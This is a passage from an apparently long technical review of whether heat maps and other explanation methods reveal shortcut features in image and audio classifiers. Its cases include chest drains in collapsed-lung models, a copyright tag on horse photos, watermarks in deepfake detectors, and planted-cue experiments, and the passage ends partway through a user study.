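A heat map that is bright over a metal token in the corner of an X-ray should make an auditor suspicious, because pneumonia would not appear there. A model's reliance on a chest drain is harder to detect. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air gathers between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a drain to let it out. On an X-ray taken after treatment, the drain lies in the area where a doctor would look for the collapse.

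*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, which matched the published results for this kind of model. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. Since 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test images already had a drain, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated, rather than untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

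The study reports no heat map. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. He then labeled the test images by hand to compare the network's performance with and without drains.

*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) shows an X-ray that a model wrongly diagnosed with a collapsed lung. The heat maps from all four explanation methods in the comparison highlighted the chest drain. They are informative because there was no collapse to explain the brightness. If a patient had both a collapsed lung and a drain, a blurry bright patch could cover both, and a doctor would probably find the map reassuring. Automatic scoring has the same weakness. The hit rate, a common score, measures how often a map's brightest point falls inside the area that radiologists have outlined, so a point on a drain counts as a hit if it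 lies within that area.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not by itself prove that the network responded to the tube, because patients with drains may have collapses that are easier to see, or may be more likely to be X-rayed in bed with a portable scanner. A cleaner comparison is between patients with and without drains when neither group has a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) attached small classifiers to successive layers of MedCLIP, a model for medical images and text, to track its confidence in a diagnosis from layer to layer. Among NIH patients without a collapsed lung, confidence in the later layers was higher for those with a drain. The extra confidence must have come from the drain or from something that tends to accompany it.

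A second set of X-rays in the same study shows how hard it is to rule out other features that appear alongside drains. The images with drains also had an "R" marker in the corner, which could itself act as a shortcut. The set contained only four collapsed lungs, so it could provide only limited evidence.

All these comparisons need drain labels, but CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, doesn't include any. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) obtained labels for some of its images, used them to train a drain detector, and discarded every image on which the detector was unsure. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong.

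Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a method that needs no drain labels. They automatically grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal activity and compared the groups' error rates. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in a high-error group and 84 percent of those in a low-error group. A reviewer comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On bone X-rays, though, the method failed to separate the subgroups the researchers already knew about.

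### The tag on the horse pictures

In the best-known case of a heat map exposing a shortcut, the model used the wrong feature, and that feature was also in the wrong place. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes the patterns of light and dark in small patches of the image. The two recognized horses about equally well.

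Heat maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation were bright over the horse and rider for the neural network, but often brightest in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, often in that corner. Researchers had used the collection for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled it "horse". Removing the tag showed that the classifier needed it on that picture, and adding it showed that the tag could produce the answer without any horse, though the meadow may have contributed.

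The edits show that the classifier responded to the tag, but not which property of the tag mattered. The classifier could not have used its color, because it works from a gray-scale copy of the image. It could have responded to the letters, to the dense, fine edges that any small text produces, or to such edges only near the bottom of the picture. Putting different text in the same corner would test whether the letters matter, and moving the same tag to the top of the picture would test whether the position does.

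Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heat map for every image in a category, such as "horse".
2. Shrink the maps and bring them all to the same size and shape.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use the links to work out how many groups there are.
4. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the maps in each one have in common.

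The third step uses a table, W, in which the entry for two maps is 1 if they are linked and 0 if they are not. A second table, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method then computes the eigenvalues of L = D − W, which describe how the maps are connected. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of completely separate groups of maps.

Suppose there are four maps, two bright in the corner and two bright in the center, and each is linked only to its partner. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. Real groups are rarely this separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins a corner map to a center map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups.

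The analysis found four groups among the horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier had used the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other parts of the riding scene in another, and the copyright tag in the remaining two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. The tag presumably produced two groups because it lands in a different place once the maps have the same shape. Two different features in the same corner could likewise easily end up in one group. The method makes localization practical for thousands of images, but a person still has to identify the feature and test the guess.

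The grouped heat maps revealed a feature that the researchers had missed when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories. The neural network needed square images, so the developers had filled the empty space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. On airplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue bands, which the network had learned to use. When the researchers changed how the space was filled, the network's output changed considerably.

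### Models trained without labels

Developers now often adapt a foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a very large dataset, to many tasks. Any shortcut in the foundation model can spread to all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in models trained without task labels. A journal published the work in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

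Such a model turns each image into a list of numbers, and two images count as similar if their lists are similar. It has no output for "horse" or "pneumonia" that a heat map could explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of patches, one from each image.

They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. When the model treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar, the strongest links were between pieces of text printed on the images. A COVID-19 classifier built on this model made no mistakes on NIH images, none of which showed the disease. On a second collection, drawn from many sources, it wrongly flagged 40 percent of the patients without COVID-19. The printed text would explain these false alarms if healthy patients' images in that collection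 carried similar text. But the maps don't show whether the model responded to particular words, the style of the lettering or the mere presence of text.

The researchers also tested CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions from the internet, on photographs of trucks. It rated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the lower left corner. When the researchers inserted a logo into every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. They then removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, and accuracy on the pictures with the logo returned to 85.0 percent. The logo's text therefore explains the drop better than its color or position, though the removed parts may also respond to other fine patterns.

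Their study of factory inspection is more like the chest drain case, because the heat maps were brightest over the real defects, with some faint brightness in the background. The detector compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones, adds up the squared differences over all pixels, and reports a defect if the total is large.

Many faint pixels can together affect a detector's result as much as one bright pixel. Suppose a detector adds up the squared differences of all pixels and reports a defect when the total exceeds 150. A scratch makes one pixel differ by 10, and noise makes 100 background pixels each differ by 1. On the map, the scratch is 100 times as bright as any other pixel, but the scratch and the background each add 100 to the total. The total is 200, so the detector reports the defect. If new software smooths the image and halves the background differences,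 the background adds only 25. The total falls to 125, and the detector misses the scratch even though it is still plainly visible.

Kauffmann and colleagues mapped the detector's score by frequency as well as by pixel and found that the background contributions came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. Blurring every image before it reached the detector prevented almost all of the loss in performance.

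An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), looked for such problems by comparing heat maps with outlines of the real defects. It found that every detector it tested used flawed strategies in at least some cases. But this comparison works best when the map is bright in the wrong place, and it could easily miss a flawed strategy when the brightness lies mostly on the defect.

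### A watermark that nobody can hear

Some companies put an inaudible watermark in the synthetic speech they generate so that others can trace it. Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, suspected that deepfake detectors might learn to recognize this watermark instead of the fake speech. They did not use heat maps, which would have been hard to interpret here. Even if a map highlighted the right moments of a recording, an auditor who played them back would hear nothing unusual.

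They trained two detectors of the same design on the same recordings. Before training one, they added a watermark called PerTh to every fake clip in its training data. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Guessing gives 50 percent.

| Test recordings | Detector trained without watermarks | Detector trained with watermarked fakes |
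|---|---|---|
| Watermark on the fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| No watermarks | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Watermark on the real speech only | 16.4% | 74.6% |

The first row shows the test a developer would probably run, and the detector with the shortcut looks excellent on it. At its normal setting, however, it missed 80 percent of the fakes without a watermark and flagged 58 percent of the real recordings that had one. The other detector flagged only 0.3 percent of those recordings. Since the clips were otherwise the same, the watermark must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence of which feature the detector uses than a comparison of patients with and without drains, because those patients may differ in many other ways.

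Müller and Debus then tested a commercial detector that they could use only from the outside. Adding PerTh to 100 real English recordings raised the number wrongly flagged from 4 to 13. Two other watermarks raised it to 10 and 7, while a fourth, WavMark, lowered it to 0, so the detector was not simply reacting to any change in the sound. These are small numbers, but the company that sells the detector confirmed that its training data had contained a lot of speech with the PerTh watermark. (Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which makes PerTh.)

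The commercial detector still caught nearly all the fakes, with or without a watermark. It had evidently learned real signs of synthetic speech too, so its reliance on the watermark mainly hurt people whose genuine recordings carried one. Müller and Debus removed the shortcut from their own detector by training it on every clip, real and fake, with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark to real speech then changed the share of it wrongly flagged as fake by less than one percentage point.

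### How the shortcuts came to light

The horse tag is good evidence that heat maps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. Lapuschkin and colleagues think the tag would probably still be unknown without heat maps, which is plausible given how many people had used those photographs. The blue bands are more mixed evidence, because people looked at the maps and missed the bands until software sorted the maps into groups.

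In the medical cases, researchers usually had a suspicion or other evidence before they looked at heat maps. Zech and colleagues made theirs after measuring the loss of accuracy, and they used a network trained specifically to recognize hospitals. They found the scanner brands and inverted colors by looking at the X-rays. They also mentioned that others had pointed out the drains in the NIH images, a year before Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published their figures. Even Kauffmann and colleagues note that earlier work had found classifiers relying on logos to recognize garbage trucks. An auditor who already knows about logos will see one in a bright corner much more readily, and published reports rarely make clear how much the researchers expected to find.

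The reports also can't show how often audits miss a shortcut, because researchers only write up the ones they find. If a heat map is bright over the lungs and the auditor approves the model, the auditor usually has nothing to publish, even if the model was using a chest drain. Testing subgroups helps only when someone has recorded the feature the model uses. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that the groups of patients on whom medical models fail do not always match the information developers have about them.

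*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) says that systematic checks for shortcuts in clinical speech recordings remain limited. It cites a study in which a model detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings. The researchers knew where the evidence was, but it could have come from the microphone, the room or the way the recordings were processed. Nobody can calculate how often audits miss shortcuts in models trained on ordinary data, because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts those models use.

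## Experiments with planted cues: when heat maps mislead

Researchers can do without the missing list by planting a shortcut themselves, as Müller and Debus did with their audio watermark. They add a cue, such as a logo, to the training images of one class and check that the trained model relies on it. They then make heat maps and count how often the maps fail to highlight the cue. They can also make maps for a model that ignores the cue and count how often those maps highlight it anyway.

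### Making sure the model uses the cue

A model may not use a planted cue, because the genuine features are still in the images. An early benchmark of this kind, Yang (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared scores between pairs of models and pairs of images, and found some methods more likely than others to mark unimportant features as important. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that such benchmarks can be wrong about what the model uses. They trained a network on dog and bird pictures from another study, in which the background always matched the animal. The network did well when shown only the animal and equally well when shown only the background, so there was no basis for requiring a correct heat map to highlight the background alone.

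In their own design, only the planted cue predicts the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and randomly gave each picture one of two new labels, with equal odds. Then they altered part of every picture labeled "positive", for example by adding a watermark. Nothing about the birds predicts these labels, so a network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time. Its chance of reaching 95 percent on 200 test pictures by luck is far below one in a trillion, so a network that does reach 95 percent must be using the altered region.

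Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a change in brightness and a shift in hue. Seventy percent of the networks passed 95 percent accuracy. For these, almost all the importance in a heat map should fall on the altered region, whatever its size. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. The altered regions covered 40 percent of the picture on average, so a random map would have placed 40 percent of the importance on them. SHAP, the best of the five methods, placed 69 percent there.

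SHAP's results also depended on the kind of cue. With watermarks, the share of importance SHAP assigned to the cue rose as the network became more accurate during training, and it was higher when the lettering was larger. For most other combinations of method and cue, the trends were weak or erratic. This is discouraging because an auditor can spot large lettering without a heat map and needs more help with faint cues.

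The maps often failed to show when a model relied on something being absent. In these experiments, a picture without a watermark belonged to the negative class, so a correct map would highlight the place where the watermark would have been. The methods tended to highlight that place less than they highlighted an actual watermark. In the invented hospital, a model might classify an X-ray as healthy because it has no bright marker, while the heat map highlights the lungs.

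Zhou and colleagues then made the labels depend partly on the birds, by keeping each original label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. Shapley values can be used to calculate how much credit the cue should get. Suppose r is 0.8 and the network is always right. The cue alone raises accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, while the bird alone can raise it to 80 at most. If the cue comes first, it earns all 50 points. If the bird comes first, the bird earns up to 30 and the cue at least 20. Averaged over the two orders, the cue earns at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 percent, and in general its share is at least 1.5 − r. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as r rose, as this predicts, but its scores for the other cues did not. SHAP divides up the output for one picture rather than the accuracy over many, so its scores might not have matched exactly, but that difference doesn't easily explain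 why the scores for the other cues showed no trend at all.

They ran similar tests on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network they trained was over 97 percent accurate. Its attention weights set how much each word contributes to its summary of the review, and some people read such weights as importance scores. But the weights hardly favored the articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the text and received 8.6 percent of the attention. Rationale models, which pick out some words and classify the review from those words alone, selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review carried information, these models sometimes picked articles from the other half and left out ones that mattered.

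Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before any real audit by training a model that must use a known cue and checking that the method highlights it. This test is sensible and takes little effort, but a method that highlights a watermark may still miss blur. The test also checks only whether the method finds the cue's location, not whether it identifies the cue as blur, noise or a shift in hue.

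### One watermark, three sets of training data

The main experiment in *Feature salience*, published in February 2026, varies only the role a watermark plays in training. The researchers took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the first, a pale, see-through logo with text lay across the top of 80 percent of the dog pictures and 20 percent of the cat pictures, which made it a useful sign of a dog. In the second, it lay across the top of half the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested them all on new pictures prepared in all three ways. The table gives the average AUC.

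| Watermarks in training | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| None | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They did best when it still indicated the same class as in training, and worst when it appeared equally often on cats. The networks in the middle row did about equally well in every condition, so they had evidently learned to cope with the watermark.

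The researchers then put the watermark on every test picture and made heat maps with five methods. For each map, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels in the picture. A ratio of 1 means the watermark got no special emphasis. Since the watermark covered about 12 percent of the picture, a ratio of 2 means it received about 24 percent of the total importance. The table gives results averaged across cats and dogs. It includes two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which differ in how they treat positive and negative contributions, and Deconvolution, an early method that traces activity back from the output to the pixels.

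| Method | Trained with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats marked | Trained with half of each marked | Trained with none marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no model involved | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The ratios are around 2 in all three columns, and they are highest for networks that never saw a watermark in training. If the maps mainly reflected what the networks had learned, the ratios in the first column would be far higher than those in the other two. A simple filter that marks sharp edges and uses no network gives 1.7. On the same pictures without the watermark, the five methods gave ratios between 1.0 and 1.2. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

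The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45 and 67 percent of the variation in these ratios, depending on the method. The watermark's role in training, as a shortcut or as an uninformative mark, explained only 2 or 3 percent.

As in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the maps also failed to show that a missing cue was evidence. For the networks with the shortcut, the absence of a mark is evidence of a cat, just as its presence is evidence of a dog. But in unmarked pictures, their maps gave the place where the mark would have been hardly more importance than the rest of the picture.

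### Brightness and the choice of zero

The watermark adds sharp edges and brightens the pixels under it. To find out which of these the methods respond to, the researchers repeated the experiment with the pixel values reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests they respond more to edges.

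The formula for integrated gradients helps explain the reversal. It multiplies each pixel's average slope by its distance from the baseline, which is usually zero. A pale watermark pixel of brightness 0.9 is 0.9 away from a black baseline. When the values are reversed, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and the zero baseline is white, so the distance is only 0.1. If the slope is the same size, the pixel's score is a ninth of what it was. An auditor could therefore see a bright or a dim watermark in the heat maps of equally good networks, depending only on whether the software stores white as 1 or 0.

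The lightness study in the same paper comes closer to testing identification because it scores properties rather than locations. The researchers used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In one version of the data, they darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures. In another, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained on the first version learned to use lightness as a shortcut, and their AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 on pictures from the second.

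The researchers then measured how much of the total importance each method assigned to lightness. For four of the five methods, the share rose in lightened pictures and fell in darkened ones, whether or not lightness had predicted anything in training. Only Deconvolution came close to the right pattern. It gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures when lightness had been a shortcut, and otherwise showed no noticeable difference between darkened and lightened pictures. Scoring named properties instead of pixels therefore doesn't help if the score mostly follows the size of the number representing the property.

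### Could the maps be right?

*Feature salience* concludes that the maps depend mostly on the test picture and very little on the network. The watermark results don't support so strong a conclusion, partly because the researchers took the absolute value of every importance score before averaging, which discards the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence against it. Most watermark pixels might count in favor of "dog" in a network with the shortcut, while positive and negative scores might cancel out in a network that has learned to ignore the watermark. If two pixels score +5 and −5, their average absolute score is 5, the same as for two pixels that both score +5, but their combined effect is zero.

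Keeping the signs might have separated the networks better, but many displays also discard them, so the experiment tests something auditors look at. A different baseline might also have helped. If integrated gradients started from the same picture without the watermark, completeness would make the scores on the watermark add up to exactly the change in output that the watermark causes. But an auditor who has both versions of the picture can get that number by running the network twice, without making a map.

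All five methods gave slightly more importance to the watermark when it had been a shortcut than when it had been uninformative. With LRP-αβ, the scores were 2.0 and 1.7. Over thousands of maps, this pattern is too regular to be chance, but it would be of little use to an auditor with a single network, who would have nothing to compare 2.0 with. Any threshold low enough to flag a network with a score of 2.0 would also flag the networks trained without watermarks, which scored 3.0.

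Those high ratios may be partly correct. A network can be sensitive to a mark that was not in its training data, because the mark covers part of the animal or resembles something the network has learned to detect. The AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.898 on clean pictures to 0.871 when half the pictures had watermarks, so the watermark did affect them. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks may also have used the watermark's pixels, as a suppressor, to recover what lay underneath. In both cases a bright watermark in the heat map could accurately show that the watermark influenced the output, but an auditor would be wrong to take it for a learned shortcut.

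Visibility may not explain everything, because in the horse pictures the maps highlighted the copyright tag for only one of the two classifiers. But those classifiers had very different designs.

### A tag, stripes and blur

An earlier study better addresses the possibility that a model assumed not to use the cue is in fact sensitive to it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured how much each network relied on the cue before looking at any explanation. They took images that the network did not assign to a certain class, added the cue that goes with that class, and calculated the fraction that switched to that class, which is the spurious score. If 180 of 200 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when researchers add a hospital tag, the score is 0.9. They called a network "spurious" if its score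 was above 0.85, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every class and every cue.

The researchers trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare heat maps. Two random images score close to 0 on this measure. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

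The table compares heat maps of tagged pictures with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high number is a success for a spurious network but a false alarm for a normal one. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of a picture, and guided backpropagation modifies the gradient by discarding negative signals on the way back through the network.

| Method | Hand X-rays, spurious network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dog breeds, spurious network | Dog breeds, normal network |
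|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods found the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the tag almost never changed the network's answers. On the dog pictures, the normal network's gradient map came closer to showing that only the tag mattered than the map of the network that relied on the tag. These false alarms are harder to dismiss than those in *Feature salience*, because the researchers had checked that adding the tag rarely changed the normal networks' answers. The tag could still have shifted those networks' scores without changing the label.

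When the cue was a blurred background, the maps of spurious networks scored between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks, so the methods mostly failed to show the cue. Even a correct map would have shown only that something about the background mattered.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks on clean pictures. If the maps are very similar, nothing in them will alert the auditor. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the maps give no useful warning of an unknown tag. The lower figures don't quite show this, because those maps differed a good deal. But an auditor usually has only one network and can't make the comparison. Even with both networks, differences between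 maps of clean pictures couldn't point to the tag, because it isn't in those pictures.

### Concept scores and training examples

Two other kinds of explanation had the same difficulty. One of them, TCAV, estimates how strongly a class depends on a concept, which the auditor defines with example images. For hand X-rays, the concepts included the planted cues and the groups of bones that radiologists examine. When Adebayo and colleagues tested the cues as concepts, TCAV's scores revealed that the network relied on the tag and the stripes, but did not reveal the blur. TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps, which makes it the better tool for checking a specific suspicion.

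When nobody tested for the tag, scores for the other concepts did not detectably differ between a spurious network and a normal one. An auditor would have seen sensible scores for the wrist and finger joints and had no reason to look further. Software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments could remove the need to guess which concepts to test, but the version tested separated the tag from its surroundings in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

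The remaining method ranks training images by how much they influence the network's error on a given test image. If the test image has a hospital tag and the network relies on tags, more of the top-ranked training images also have tags. This helps only if the auditor chooses a tagged test image and notices what the results have in common. A standard quality score for this method counts how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. This score went up for the spurious networks because their tagged training images all came from one class, so it could make a faulty network look more trustworthy.

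Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
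|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the concept scores led the typical participant to reject the spurious model, and only when there was a warning. The heat maps helped somewhat. People who saw them rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions and had no warning did not make that distinction. But a 3 on this scale means the reviewer is undecided, and a hospital might well go ahead with a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

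When an auditor already suspects a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the heat map on images that contain the cue, for the class that goes with it. Their own experiments produced false alarms, so it would be wise to add the cue to other images as well and see whether the model's answers change.

### Pooling many maps

The experiments so far mostly judge maps one at a time, but a weak signal may become clearer over hundreds of images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, pool maps using "segment attribution tables". They use another model to divide each picture into named segments, such as "eyes", "mane" or "hooves". They then average the heat-map scores within each segment, rank the segments in each picture, and average over all the pictures.

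A segment attribution table groups cases by name, so it keeps every case of a watermark together under "watermark", even if the mark appears in different corners of different images. The spectral relevance analysis that exposed the horse tag groups maps by where they are bright, so it would probably split those cases among several groups.

Hinns and Martens tested this on pictures of horses and zebras, with watermarks in random corners of some zebra pictures. They trained networks with different proportions of marked zebras and made tables from test pictures that all had watermarks. The watermark stood out clearly in the table once 15 percent of the training zebras had one, but accuracy on clean and marked test pictures stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25 percent. An auditor could therefore have noticed the problem in the table while accuracy still gave little reason for suspicion.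 When every training zebra had a watermark, the network called every clean picture a horse.

This is evidence in favor of heat maps, and it seems at odds with the cat and dog experiment. The networks were all tested on the same marked pictures, so the watermark's visibility can't explain why its rank rose with the proportion of marked zebras in training. One likely reason for the difference is that Hinns and Martens average the signed scores within a segment before taking the absolute value, so opposing scores cancel. They also rank the watermark against other parts of the same picture, such as the eyes, rather than against the average pixel. Nobody has yet shown which of these choices matters, but running both calculations on the same maps would be easy.

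The watermark could appear in the table only because the researchers had put it on the list of segments. They gave the segmentation model a list of twelve named parts, and replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. An auditor who didn't suspect a watermark might leave it off the list, although the segmentation model can also choose segments without one.

They also tried the method on photographs of people doing activities in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls or diving under water. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one whose training data also included other surroundings. For the second network, the person mattered more and the rock, water and sea generally mattered less. Even so, "person" came first in only one of the six tables (three activities for each network).

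A segment's name still doesn't identify the property the network uses. In the zebra experiment, the watermarks had the same color and size but different text, so the network had no consistent wording to learn. It could have used the color, the size or the fine edges of the lettering.

### Repairs that use explanations

If explanations carry useful information about shortcuts, they should help to repair a model. Delzer and Bender tested this in their reproducibility study under deliberately harsh conditions. For most of their datasets, they used 800 training images, with only eight in the rarest combination of class and cue. They scored each model by its average accuracy over all four combinations, so that it could not do well just by following the shortcut.

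The table shows four of the repairs on five tasks. In the first four tasks, the cue appeared in half the images of one class and 2 percent of the other. The imbalance in the last task occurred naturally. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's final layer on a small balanced set. Group DRO, described earlier, concentrates on the worst-served group. The other two repairs use explanations. RR-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue and penalizes the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data.

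| Task and planted or natural cue | No repair | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's color cast | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
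| Maturity of ovarian follicles; follicle size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Explanation-based repairs did best on most tasks, and CFKD came first in six of the nine comparisons in the full study. But on the cancer images in this table, neither of the explanation-based repairs shown helped. The comparison also favors CFKD because the judge Delzer and Bender used in place of a human expert was a second network trained on balanced data, which had never learned the shortcut. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers.

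CFKD works by changing images and checking the answers, so its success doesn't show that heat maps work. The other repairs require labels showing which training images contain the cue, and Delzer and Bender tried to find those images by grouping heat maps with spectral relevance analysis. This worked almost perfectly for background brightness, but in one version of the smiling task, only six of the 30 images it put into one of the rare groups belonged there. With labels of this quality, RR-ClArC reached 57.0 percent on that version, compared with 68.7 percent with correct labels.

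The poor result surprised them, since the same technique had found the copyright tag on the horse pictures. But every picture in the smiling task had a watermark in the same corner, and only its boldness differed, so grouping the maps had to pick up a difference in how that corner affected the output. The tiny groups probably made this harder. Individual signed maps sometimes showed the difference. On one picture of a person who wasn't smiling, for example, the mouth counted toward the correct answer and the bold watermark counted against it.

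For hair color, the technique never produced usable labels for gender. It often grouped the pictures by background color instead, and on some of the cancer images it picked out a black bar that covered part of the picture. Delzer and Bender had planted neither. They suspect that both became linked to the classes by chance when they selected a small sample, so the maps may have pointed to real shortcuts even though these results counted as failures. They could not check this because they had no labels for the background color or the bar.

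## Experiments with people: what they infer from a heat map

Even when a heat map shows the right location, its reader still has to guess which feature the model is using there. This would matter less if people usually guessed well. Researchers have tested how well people guess mostly by asking them what a model responds to, or how it will treat a picture they haven't seen.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict a network's outputs for 14 new pictures. In half the questions, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and in the other half, a horse. With each new picture, they saw 12 similar training pictures and the network's outputs for them. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and detected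 an animal that wasn't there in three. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the 12 training pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, but nobody saw a heat map of the new picture.

Participants with heat maps were right 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without. The difference was less than one picture in 14 and only just reached statistical significance. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 pictures, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent. Participants didn't know this proportion, but they had evidently worked out little of how the network behaved.

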